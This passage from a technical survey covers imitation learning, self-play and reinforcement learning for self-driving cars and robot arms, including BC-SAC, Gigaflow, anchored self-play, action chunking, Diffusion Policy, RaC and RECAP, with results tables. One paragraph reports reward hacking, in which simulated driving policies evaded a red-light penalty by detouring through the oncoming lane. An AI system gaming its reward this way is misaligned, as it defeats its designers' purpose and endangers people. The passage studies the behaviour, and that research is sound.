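The first average is over simulated drives by the policy. R is the reward at each step, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The second average is over the recorded human drives and is the usual behavior-cloning objective, with λ setting its weight. The policy learns from both terms in familiar situations, but mostly from the reward where there are few recordings.

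BC-SAC's reward penalizes only collisions and leaving the road. If d is the distance in meters to the nearest other vehicle, the collision reward is min(d − 1, 0), which is zero at a distance of one meter or more and falls to −1 at contact. The off-road reward is zero until the car comes within a meter of the road's edge, −1 at the edge, and −2 from one meter beyond it. ChauffeurNet had applied similar penalties to artificially altered recordings, but BC-SAC's policy was also trained on the results of its own actions. The reward does not include traffic rules, comfort or reaching a destination, so the policy had to learn these from human drivers.

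The main training set came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 6.4 million ten-second segments. To find hard cases, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would crash, or nearly crash, when it drove a segment in simulation. They trained it on about 86,000 segments that people had labeled, then used it to rank a separate set of 4 million segments by difficulty. The table gives results from training on the hardest tenth of that set, which they found worked best overall. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road.

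| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all driving | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest 1%, BC-SAC had 55% fewer failures than behavior cloning and 38% fewer than closed-loop imitation, which itself had 27% fewer than cloning. Closed-loop imitation lets the policy drive in the simulator and trains it until a second network can't distinguish its driving from a human's. The policy therefore practices in states it reached itself, but with no explicit penalty for crashing. The failure rates are only a rough guide to how much practice and reward each contributed, because the methods also differed in other details.

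Plain cloning's failure rate rose the most as situations got harder. When trained on all 6.4 million segments, it failed in 4.4% of ordinary cases and 9.7% of the hardest ones. BC-SAC's failure rate rose only from 3.4% to 3.7%.

BC-SAC was safer but covered less distance than either imitation method, and on ordinary driving it failed slightly more often than closed-loop imitation. In a further experiment, a small reward for progress made the car cover considerably more distance with little loss of safety. RL alone was even slower than BC-SAC, and it swerved and braked abruptly because it had no human example to follow.

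All these tests replayed the recorded movements of other road users, so those road users could not brake when the policy did something the human driver had not. Lu and colleagues sorted 80 failures by cause, 40 each from BC-SAC and closed-loop imitation. BC-SAC had fewer sideswipes (8 against 16) and left the road less often (2 against 8). But in 15 of its failures, compared with 6 for closed-loop imitation, another road user ran into the policy's car when it was no longer where the human driver's car had been in the recording. Real drivers might have avoided some of those collisions.

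### Self-play

In *self-play*, every simulated road user runs the policy being trained, so the traffic reacts to each driver's actions. When one copy makes a mistake, it creates an emergency for the others, and the surrounding drivers improve as the policy does. Self-play can produce many near-crashes without engineers scripting them.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple built a simulator for this called Gigaflow. Up to 150 road users at a time drove to random destinations on altered versions of eight maps. One network with six million parameters controlled all of them, from trucks to pedestrians. The reward combined reaching the goal with penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration, among other terms. Each road user had its own random weights on these terms, so some drove cautiously and a few would drive against traffic. The network received the weights of the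 road user it was controlling but not those of the others, so it had to handle unpredictable neighbors.

A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometers, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving, and took under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. Most of this driving was routine. To focus on the rest, the training software discarded samples in which an action had turned out about as well as the critic predicted, which made up as much as 80% of the total. By contrast, when behavior cloning uses unfiltered logs, routine moments dominate the average loss.

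Trained without any recorded human driving, the policy beat the best specialist systems on three closed-loop benchmarks. One of them, Waymax, uses scenes from Waymo's recordings. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all of them and judged that only five were both caused by the policy and avoidable. The rest came from scenarios that began with a collision or from the behavior of the simulated traffic.

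In a longer simulation, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometers between incidents, over three times the distance human drivers cover between police-reported crashes. The two figures are not comparable, because every other driver in the simulation was a copy of the policy set to put safety first, and the policy received the positions of nearby road users directly instead of having to find them in camera images.

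*SHRED (2026)*, a more recent self-play system, gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate rewards and physical models. It also uses no human driving data.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Driving policies trained by self-play, where they practice only with copies of themselves, may develop conventions that people don't share. If the reward depends only on arriving safely, a whole population could learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Gigaflow prevented this with carefully chosen reward terms. *SPACeR (2025)* instead rewarded policies for staying close to a large model of human driving during self-play.

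Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how little human driving would be enough. They first trained a policy τ, the *anchor*, by behavior cloning on as little as ten minutes of driving and then froze it. Next they trained a new policy π from scratch in self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They also added a *KL penalty*, which grows as π's action probabilities depart from the anchor's:

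λ · Σ τ(a | s) log[τ(a | s) / π(a | s)], summed over all actions a and averaged over the states that π itself reaches.

Suppose the anchor assigns probability 0.9 to yielding and 0.1 to driving on. The sum is about 0.04 if π assigns 0.8 to yielding, and about 1.76 if it assigns only 0.1. The policy can still depart from the anchor if doing so earns enough extra reward. This matters because a policy cloned from half an hour of driving does not drive well. RLHF for language models uses a similar penalty.

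The comparison below used 10,000 held-out scenarios of nine seconds each, with recorded human traffic. The imitation model predicts movements as tokens and had additional closed-loop training.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
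| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Cars trained by self-play with 30 minutes of human driving data had a third as many at-fault collisions as cars trained by self-play alone, and less than half as many as cars trained by imitation on 52 days of data. Adding more human data to self-play did not clearly change the number of at-fault collisions. The human data also made these collisions milder, reducing the share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour from 23% to 2%. Cars trained with it left more room, yielded at intersections and rushed less, taking 64 steps to finish a scenario instead of 38. But they left the road about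 twice as often as cars trained by self-play alone.

The method used more human driving data than the half hour of demonstrations, since the self-play scenes also took their maps, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings. But the result suggests that policies can learn most of the skill of driving in simulation and pick up local customs from a small sample of demonstrations. The imitation model scored highest on a standard measure of how humanlike the driving is, yet even with 52 days of data it had at least twice as many at-fault collisions as the anchored policies with 30 minutes or more.

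Self-play can even build on driving customs learned in another city. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate human drivers in Boston, then used it as both the starting point and the anchor for self-play on a map of Singapore, where people drive on the left. The policy's success at reaching its goal in simulation rose from 42% to over 90%, and its driving became more like that of Singapore's drivers. Training used no recordings from Singapore, only the map and basic facts such as speed limits and traffic density.

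### What simulated practice misses

The tests with human traffic have the same weakness as Lu and colleagues' tests, because recorded drivers do not react. Cornelisse and colleagues showed that such replay tests can favor the wrong policy. When they trained cars directly against recorded traffic, the at-fault collision rate in the replay test fell to between 0.2% and 0.3%, lower than for any policy in the table. But in traffic that reacted, the same cars crashed more than the anchored self-play policies did. On the 200 most difficult interactive scenarios, the anchored policies' at-fault collision rate rose from about 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%, though some of those crashes were almost unavoidable.

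A poorly written reward causes a different kind of failure. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the result on real roads. Their simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the intersection and penalized cars for crossing it. Some cars learned to go around the line through the oncoming lane. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns its reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose. Reward hacking accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they examined. Most of the others arose because the CARLA test defined a violation differently from the training simulator.

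Right of way was a subtler problem. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road that should have yielded. No cars collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the yield line from the policy changed who yielded in only one encounter. The cars had learned to negotiate with one another but not to follow the rule that human drivers expect, which was not part of the reward. Sisask and colleagues found it hard to write a formula for whether a car has yielded properly, and suggest learning such behavior from human data.

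Sisask and colleagues' policies scored 30 or less on one CARLA benchmark, against Gigaflow's 93. The low scores don't refute Gigaflow, because their networks were about a tenth the size and were trained on far less driving and never on CARLA's maps. Gigaflow also rarely ran red lights. Sisask and colleagues believe it modeled the lights in much the same way as they did, and they could not explain why their own policies ran them more often.

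Most self-play policies receive a list of nearby objects, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* by using DAgger with a program as the expert. An RL-trained policy with full access to the simulator's state supplied the right path for every car, while a second policy drove using only simple rendered camera views. The researchers then adapted the second policy's vision to real images. In a photorealistic simulator it scored 38.5, against 35.7 for the same kind of network trained on human driving. The gain came mainly from scenarios of medium difficulty. On the most extreme ones, the self-play version did worse, scoring 21.6 against 32.5 for the human-trained one.

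*DriveZero (2026)*, a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, helps explain what simulated experts add by comparing camera-based planners that learned from different sources. Copying an RL-trained driver gave a score of 93.6, slightly below the 93.9 from copying humans. The score rose to 94.4 when the planner also learned what the RL-trained driver would do if it were heading somewhere else. Human recordings can't provide this because they show only the route the driver took. Xiaomi has also used the RL-trained driver, with self-play, in a small fleet on real roads. It released a video of the car in dense traffic but no crash or intervention rates.

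### How companies build rare cases

Companies describe the design of their own training methods in more detail than the results. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three systems built from one large model. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator creates situations for it, and the Critic judges the driving. In one training loop, the Driver practices in the Simulator with RL. In the other, the Critic flags poor driving on real driverless trips, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data. Waymo then tests the changes in simulation before releasing them. As in DAgger, the learner trains on situations it reached itself, but here software proposes the corrections.

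Waymo reports more than a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. That figure covers the whole service, including its sensors and maps, so it doesn't measure how much either training loop contributes.

In 2026 Waymo reported that it had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles. A hazard that occurs once in a million miles would have appeared about 200 times in that distance instead of six. But one that occurs once in a billion miles would still have had only an 18% chance of appearing.

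Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model to simulate such events. It generates matching camera and laser data for scenes that Waymo's cars may never have encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. The model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange its road users, or replay a real drive with the car acting differently. Waymo has shown examples of these scenes but has not published how much practice in them improves the Driver. Training on the elephant scene would require realistic images, plausible movement by the animal, and a way to score the car's response.

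NVIDIA offers other developers similar tools. *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* introduced AlpaGym, software for closed-loop training of driving policies with RL. NVIDIA also supplied a learned traffic model that reacts to the car, which addresses the main weakness of replayed logs. The announcement does not report how much this training improves driving.

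General knowledge from outside driving can also help with unfamiliar scenes. Waymo uses a vision-language model based on Google's Gemini. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside an otherwise clear lane, and the model can prompt the car to take another route. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea in CARLA. One model with general pretraining interpreted the scene and wrote an instruction, such as to slow down and wait for a gap, and a second model turned the instruction into a path. The system beat the previous best by 4.8 points on Bench2Drive overall and by 8.0 points on 11 kinds of rare scenario.

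Some companies also check the learned policy's decisions while the vehicle is driving. The truck developer PlusAI (2026) says it trains with self-play but screens every path the policy proposes for collisions and other basic violations before the truck follows one. Waymo's cars also have a separate checking layer.

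## Robot manipulation: what made copying work with continuous actions

Manipulation, the use of robot arms and hands to move objects, leaves less room for error than keeping a car in its lane. If a robot is a few millimeters off when it slots in a battery or pries the lid off a small cup, the attempt fails. Behavior cloning is also difficult here because people do the same task in different ways, and a policy that averages their actions may do something none of them would do. Another difficulty is that a robot's actions are continuous quantities such as joint angles, which no learner copies exactly, so the robot is always slightly off the expert's path.

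Two techniques, action chunking and diffusion, nevertheless helped cloned policies learn delicate tasks by 2023. Theory published in 2025 helps explain why these techniques work.

### Several correct actions

Suppose a robot has to move its gripper past a bottle. In half of the demonstrations the operator passes 20 centimeters to the left, and in the other half 20 centimeters to the right. A network trained on squared error outputs a single sideways distance u, with right as positive, and minimizes

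½(u − 20)² + ½(u + 20)² = u² + 400.

The loss is lowest at u = 0, which sends the robot straight into the bottle. Passing on the right, as half the operators did, would raise the loss from 400 to 800.

A navigation command solved this problem for cars at junctions, but an operator who goes left around a bottle may have no reason that could be written as a command. The policy instead needs a probability distribution with two peaks, from which it picks one. Engineers can get two peaks by dividing the range of movement into bins and predicting a probability for each. But if the policy chooses again at every step, it may go left in one step and right in the next, and jitter in front of the bottle.

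### ALOHA and action chunks

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALOHA, a two-armed robot system that costs less than $20,000, and ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), an algorithm for training it. An operator moves two small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger "follower" arms copy their joint angles. The system records the joint positions and images from four webcams 50 times a second. It stores the leader's joint angles as the actions, because the difference between the leader's and follower's angles determines how hard the follower pushes.

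An ACT policy predicts target joint positions for the next k steps at once, which divides the number of decisions in a run by k. If fifty demonstrations total ten minutes, each lasts about 12 seconds, or 600 steps. With chunks of 100 steps, the policy would make six decisions instead of 600, so errors would have fewer chances to compound. However, a whole chunk is harder to predict than a single action.

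Chunks also help with pauses. Operators sometimes hold still before the next movement. A policy that receives only the current images and joint positions has no information about how long the pause has lasted, so it can get stuck, like the cloned cars that never pulled away from a red light. A chunk that spans the pause includes the movement that ends it.

If the robot carried out each chunk in full, new camera images would affect its actions only every k steps, which can make the motion jerky. ACT therefore predicts a new chunk at every step and averages all its predictions for the current step, giving the oldest the most weight. To handle differences between demonstrations, a second network compresses each recorded action sequence into a short code during training. The policy receives this code as an input, so it can learn to match each demonstration's style instead of averaging across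 styles. When the trained policy runs on the robot, the code is set to zero.

Zhao and colleagues reported success rates of 80–90% on tasks such as opening a translucent condiment cup and slotting in a battery, using a policy trained on about ten minutes of demonstrations. The robot arms are accurate only to within 5 to 8 millimeters, so the policy had to use its cameras to correct their errors.

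### Diffusion Policy

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, dealt with the problem of several correct actions by borrowing a method from image generators. Training takes a recorded action sequence A, adds random noise ε, and has the network predict the noise from the noisy sequence and the robot's observations O. The loss is

‖ε − ε_θ(O, A + ε, k)‖²,

where ε_θ is the network's prediction and k indicates how much noise training added. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in small steps until a usable sequence of actions remains.

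The loss is still a squared error, so the network still averages, but only over the demonstrations that could have produced the noisy action sequence it receives. Once a sequence leans clearly to the left of the bottle, the network averages over demonstrations that passed on the left, and each further step brings the sequence closer to them. Which side the sequence ends up on depends on randomness in the starting noise and the later steps. The robot carries out several of the predicted actions before it plans again, which makes it less likely to switch sides midway.

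Chi and colleagues illustrated this with a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go around it on either side. Diffusion Policy used both sides across runs but kept to one side within each run. Two earlier methods favored one side, and a third did not keep to either. The drawback is that the network has to run several times for each decision. With 10 noise-removal steps instead of the 100 used in training, a decision took 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

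Chi and colleagues reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods, which is not a success rate, across 15 tasks from four benchmarks, some simulated and some on real robots.

Both techniques spread to *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a shift in these models from actions divided into bins toward continuous actions generated by diffusion and similar methods. It also describes chunking as a practical compromise that improves stability and speed.

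### Exponential error in a stable system

The quadratic bound depends on how often the learner's action differs from the expert's. This measure is useless with continuous actions, because a clone that turns a joint by 30.01 degrees instead of 30 counts as wrong, so its error rate is 100% however close it comes. Performance depends instead on how large the errors are and whether they shrink or grow as the robot moves.

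Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that they can grow exponentially even in systems that look forgiving. In the tasks they studied, the physical system is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. This holds both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. The system and the expert are also smooth and free of randomness. From n demonstrations, a learner can get its average error on the expert's states down to about ε, which shrinks as n grows. Yet on at least one task in the family, the extra cost of running the learned policy is at least

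C · min(1.05^T · ε, c),

where T is the horizon and C and c do not depend on it. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200, which at ALOHA's recording rate is four seconds.

The theorem covers every learner that has only the expert's recordings and produces a "simple" policy. A policy is simple if its average action depends only on the current state and varies smoothly with it, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. This includes learners that use reinforcement learning on the recordings, even if they know the reward.

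An example in one dimension shows how a clone can destabilize a stable system. It follows a case in the slides Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*. Let x be the gripper's offset from its intended path, and suppose that at each step

next x = 0.9x + u,

where u is the robot's correction. With no correction, the offset shrinks by 10% a step. The expert's rule is u = −0.4x, which halves it. But suppose the expert never strays from the path, so that every recording shows x = 0 and u = 0. Any rule of the form u = kx fits these recordings perfectly, including u = 0.15x, which makes the offset 1.05 times larger at every step. An initial error of 1 millimeter becomes 131 millimeters after 100 steps. Further recordings of the same kind don't help, because they also contain no offsets.

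In this example, the clone could stay safe by never correcting. The proof rules this out by adding a second direction of movement, in which the recordings show the expert making corrections. The learner could be facing either of two systems that produce identical recordings. Both are stable if left alone, but one depends on an interaction between the two directions to stay stable, and copying the demonstrated corrections removes that interaction.

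With one choice of constants, each step then multiplies an offset in the unrecorded direction by 1.5 + k in one system and by −0.875 + k in the other, where k is the clone's response to that offset. The offset shrinks in the first system only if k is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in the second only if k is between −0.125 and 1.875. No value of k shrinks it in both systems, and even the best compromise lets it grow by 19% a step. A learner that knew which system it was in could choose a k that shrinks the offset there.

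Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system of this kind. As training continued, the clone's error on held-out recordings fell, but its error when controlling the system rose. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but these errors did not build up, and random actions eventually did better than every learned policy. Diffusion Policy did better than plain cloning, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further.

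Diffusion may help here because a policy that chooses at random between two opposite corrections soon picks the one that cancels the offset. Policies that can produce such varied actions might therefore be useful beyond the bottle problem, even when the expert always acts the same way, though Simchowitz and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

The result is worse for systems that are unstable on their own, such as one in which every offset doubles at each step. In the worst case, the error grows like 2^T until it reaches a ceiling, and no learner can prevent this using only the expert's recordings. According to the slides, such systems occur in aeronautics but are less typical of manipulation.

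### Why chunks stop the growth

The clone in the one-dimensional example fails because its wrong response to an offset makes the offset larger, and it then responds more strongly. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) showed that chunks can break this feedback loop. While a chunk runs, the clone doesn't react to new observations, so the system's own stability has time to shrink the offset.

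Suppose the same clone plans each chunk on the false assumption that the offset will shrink by 35% a step. From an offset of x, it plans corrections of 0.15x, 0.15 × 0.65x, 0.15 × 0.65²x and so on, and makes them all before observing again.

| Chunk length | Change in the offset over one chunk | Offset after 96 steps, starting from 1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.05 | 108 mm |
| 2 | × 1.04 | 7.4 mm |
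| 4 | × 0.94 | 0.24 mm |
| 8 | × 0.67 | 0.008 mm |

The corrections are still in the wrong direction, but with chunks of four or more actions they no longer outweigh the natural decay. Zhang and colleagues proved that in stable systems, a fairly short chunk is enough to keep the total error of a run to at most a constant times the error on the recordings, however long the task is. The clone must be stable under its model of the system, but that model doesn't have to be accurate.

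The guarantee also requires the robot to carry out each predicted chunk rather than plan again after every step, so the proof does not directly cover ACT's method of averaging overlapping chunks. Chunks much longer than necessary add little benefit and leave the robot unable to react to surprises.

Many robot arms meet the stability condition because they take target positions as commands. A fast low-level controller moves the arm to the target and holds it there, so small disturbances die out. ALOHA's actions are target positions. Chi and colleagues found that Diffusion Policy consistently worked better when it commanded positions instead of velocities.

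Zhang and colleagues tested chunks on a simulated task in which a robot hangs up a tool. Carrying out slightly more of each predicted sequence raised the success rate sharply, while the length of the prediction mattered less. The demonstrations came from a trained policy with no randomness and full access to the simulator's state, so neither conflicting demonstrations nor missing information can explain this gain. This supports the explanation based on stability. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is not stable on its own, chunking failed badly.

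### Noise during demonstrations

When the system is unstable, the recordings have to change. Zhang and colleagues analyzed a simple method that adds random noise to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out but records the actions the expert intended. In the one-dimensional example, noise pushes x away from zero and the expert responds with −0.4x, so the recordings show the right correction. ALVINN's shifted camera images served a similar purpose, but Pomerleau had to calculate the corrections. Noise also pushes the system furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so these directions get the most data.

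Zhang and colleagues proved that when a learner trains on half clean and half noisy runs, its error over a run grows at most in proportion to the length of the run. The clean runs matter because the noisy ones stray from the path the expert would normally take. The proof assumes that the system and the policies are smooth, that the expert can recover from disturbances, and that the noise is not too large.

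In HalfCheetah, this method performed about as well as DAgger, even though it never ran the learned policy to collect data. Adding noise of about 0.4 to each part of the action, on a scale from −1 to 1, improved performance if the recordings kept the intended actions. Recording the noisy actions instead was catastrophic. More noise was better, up to a point.

Noise is harder to use in delicate work. Zhao and colleagues decided against it for ALOHA because a disturbance during a precise movement can make the task fail, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for highly dexterous robots. Chunks are easier to use for an arm with a good position controller because they require no change to the demonstrations. Noise can help with running robots and other systems that are unstable on their own.

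### What more demonstrations buy

Chunks and noise keep a robot close to situations it has seen, but they don't teach it to handle a new kitchen or an unfamiliar cup. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that performance in new places and with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments, training objects, or environment-object pairs. When the environments and objects stayed the same, performance showed no clear power law in the number of demonstrations. A team recording another hundred demonstrations should therefore usually record them in new places with new objects.

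For a task in which the robot arranges a computer mouse, the fitted curve predicts that a normalized score of 0.99 in new settings would take 1,191 environment-object pairs. The estimate is rough because the curve is fitted to only six data points, too few to test whether performance levels off before it becomes perfect, as it may in driving.

### Manipulation in late 2026

Openly released robot models still fail most of the time on unfamiliar tasks. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 VLAs on 270 simulated scenes, with 50 attempts at each. All 12 had trained on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. Some scenes were new examples of LIBERO's kinds of task, while others introduced kinds of object, layout, instruction or task that LIBERO does not include.

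| Model | New examples of familiar tasks | Unfamiliar kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (best overall) | 64.1% | 45.5% |
| DeepThinkVLA (second) | 47.2% | 14.8% |
| SimpleVLA-RL | 12.3% | 0.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 32.9% | 7.2% |

SimpleVLA-RL had a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO itself, so a model's score on a familiar benchmark can be a very poor predictor of its performance on other tasks. Unfamiliar tasks that combined several skills were the hardest, and nine of the 12 models never completed one. Xiao and colleagues scored how much of its normal performance a model kept when they changed the scene or interfered with the robot's control. The average score, out of 100, fell from 16.5 with one category of disturbance to 2.9 with three.

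These numbers don't measure what the strongest unreleased robot models can do. The time limit was also strict, at only 10% more steps than people needed on average. But the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks fits a general point in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), that recognizing a new cup isn't enough to determine how to grip it.

Many of the failures may come more from missing examples than from limits of the models. Xiao and colleagues collected 50 successful demonstrations for each of 21 of the scenes in which all 12 models had failed every time, and created variations aimed at the weaknesses they had found. Further training on this data raised π0.5's success rate on six other scenes from that group by 72.4 percentage points. Six scenes are a small test, but the result fits the scaling study and the driving experiments on rare lane changes,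 where demonstrations also helped most when they covered situations the earlier data lacked.

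## Corrections, practice and imperfect demonstrations in manipulation

Letting a robot work until it starts to fail can reveal which situations its training data lacks. DAgger does this, and roboticists made it practical for human experts by letting a person take control of the robot. They have also trained robots on the robots' own unaided attempts, including failed ones, which requires a way to mark which behavior to repeat.

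### Taking over

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) introduced human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger. A person who takes over keeps full control until the car is safe again, and only the person's own actions join the training data. Full control avoids the problem that the drone pilots had with a joystick that did not move the drone. Kelly and colleagues argued that sharing control doesn't solve this problem, because if a weighted coin toss decides at each step whose command the car follows, the controls seem to lag and people tend to overcorrect.

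Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated stationary obstacles. The HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, while the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that these results carry little statistical weight because there were so few drives. The method also depends on people reacting in time, but an operator usually has more time to react when supervising a robot that is folding a shirt than when supervising a car.

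### Collecting recoveries on purpose

An operator who takes over from a robot usually finishes the step at which it was failing. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RaC* that the operator should back up first. If the robot is about to miss a shirt's collar with a hanger, the operator moves the hanger back to a familiar position above the shirt, then inserts it. Moving back teaches the robot to retry. It is also easier to learn than the insertion, because it can end at any of many suitable starting positions, while few final positions count as a successful insertion.

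RaC turns this into two rules. Every takeover must consist of a recovery followed by a correction, and the attempt must end after the takeover. Otherwise the policy would start the next step from a situation it might never have reached on its own. In a simulated assembly task, operators who did not follow the first rule recorded three to ten times as many frames of correction as of recovery. With the rule, the ratio stayed between one and two. In DROID, a widely used collection of ordinary robot demonstrations, Hu and colleagues found a recovery in only 3.68% of the episodes they sampled.

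If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, the chance of success within n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.6, allowing three attempts instead of one raises the chance of completing a step from 60% to 94%, and the chance of completing a task with five such steps from 8% to 72%. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that the robot can recover from every failure.

A RaC policy trained on five hours of data hung a shirt on a rack in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The robots and set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough. In Hu and colleagues' tests on this task, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as recording full demonstrations and also beat HG-DAgger.

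The learning algorithm was still behavior cloning, so the gain came from the data, though the recoveries may not explain all of it. Whenever a policy completed the whole task unaided, that run was also added to the training set without counting toward the budget of human data. The policies trained only on full demonstrations had no such extra runs.

### How RECAP works

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π∗0.6* that taking over to correct a robot disrupts the task, that even experts intervene with varying quality, and that corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. When a robot folds shirts almost as fast as the operator, the operator has trouble correcting it. Their method, RECAP, therefore combines corrections with practice. The robotics company Physical Intelligence used it to train π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model. After pretraining on tens of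 thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tuning on demonstrations of one task, the model goes through one or more rounds of the following steps.

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network, the *value function*, trains on all the data for the task so far, including the original demonstrations. It learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
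3. The software uses these predictions to calculate each action's *advantage*, which measures whether things went better or worse than expected after it.
4. The policy trains by imitation on all the data, including the failures, with an extra input that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. When the robot works, this input is always set to positive.

Each step costs one point, so if the value function expects 400 more steps, the value V is −400. The advantage is calculated over 50 steps, which is one second:

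advantage = V(50 steps later) − V(now) − 50.

If the value function's estimate has then fallen to 330 more steps, the advantage is −330 + 400 − 50 = 20, because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot has dropped a cup and the estimate has risen to 600, the advantage is −250. Amin and colleagues counted an action as positive if its advantage exceeded a threshold, which they usually set so that about 40% of the new data qualified. They marked every human correction as positive, regardless of the value function's estimate.

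Imitation with these labels can produce a better policy than the one that generated the data. By Bayes' rule,

P(action | positive) = P(action) × P(positive | action) / P(positive).

Suppose a robot picks up a shirt in a slow way 80% of the time and in a fast way 20% of the time. The slow way gets a positive label 20% of the time and the fast way 70%. The fast way then makes up 0.14 / (0.16 + 0.14), or 47%, of the positive examples, so a policy that learns to imitate them will use it more than twice as often as before. But if no one had ever tried the fast way, the policy could not have learned it from the labels. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP explores little and depends on randomness in the policy and on human takeovers to find new solutions.

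### What RECAP achieved

The table compares the policies after RECAP with the same policies after fine-tuning on demonstrations alone. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour.

| Task | Unaided attempts collected | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up 50% |
| Folding varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
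| Making a double espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Assembling boxes in a factory | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled |
| Folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up | About 1,000 | 658 | 97% success |

Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. But throughput on the boxes fell after the first round and rose only after the second.

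The T-shirt and shorts task is the clearest evidence that practice helps without corrections. The demonstrations had already produced a reliable but slow policy, and the robot became faster by learning from its own attempts. Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same data with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, and advantage-weighted regression, an established method that imitates actions with a high advantage and largely ignores the rest. Neither clearly improved on the starting policy, so extra data alone does not explain RECAP's gain on this task. However, PPO was at a disadvantage because it normally relies on a steady supply of new attempts, which real robots cannot easily provide.

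The other results are harder to interpret. On espresso and varied laundry, where RECAP helped most, the robots learned from corrections, rewards and hundreds of new attempts together. Amin and colleagues did not compare this with spending the same operator time on more demonstrations, or with training on the corrections alone. They describe the collar experiment as learning without any interventions, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for it.

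They also acknowledge that RECAP still needs people to judge attempts, make corrections and reset the scene. It learns in batches, so the policy does not improve while the robot is working.

### Later tests of RECAP

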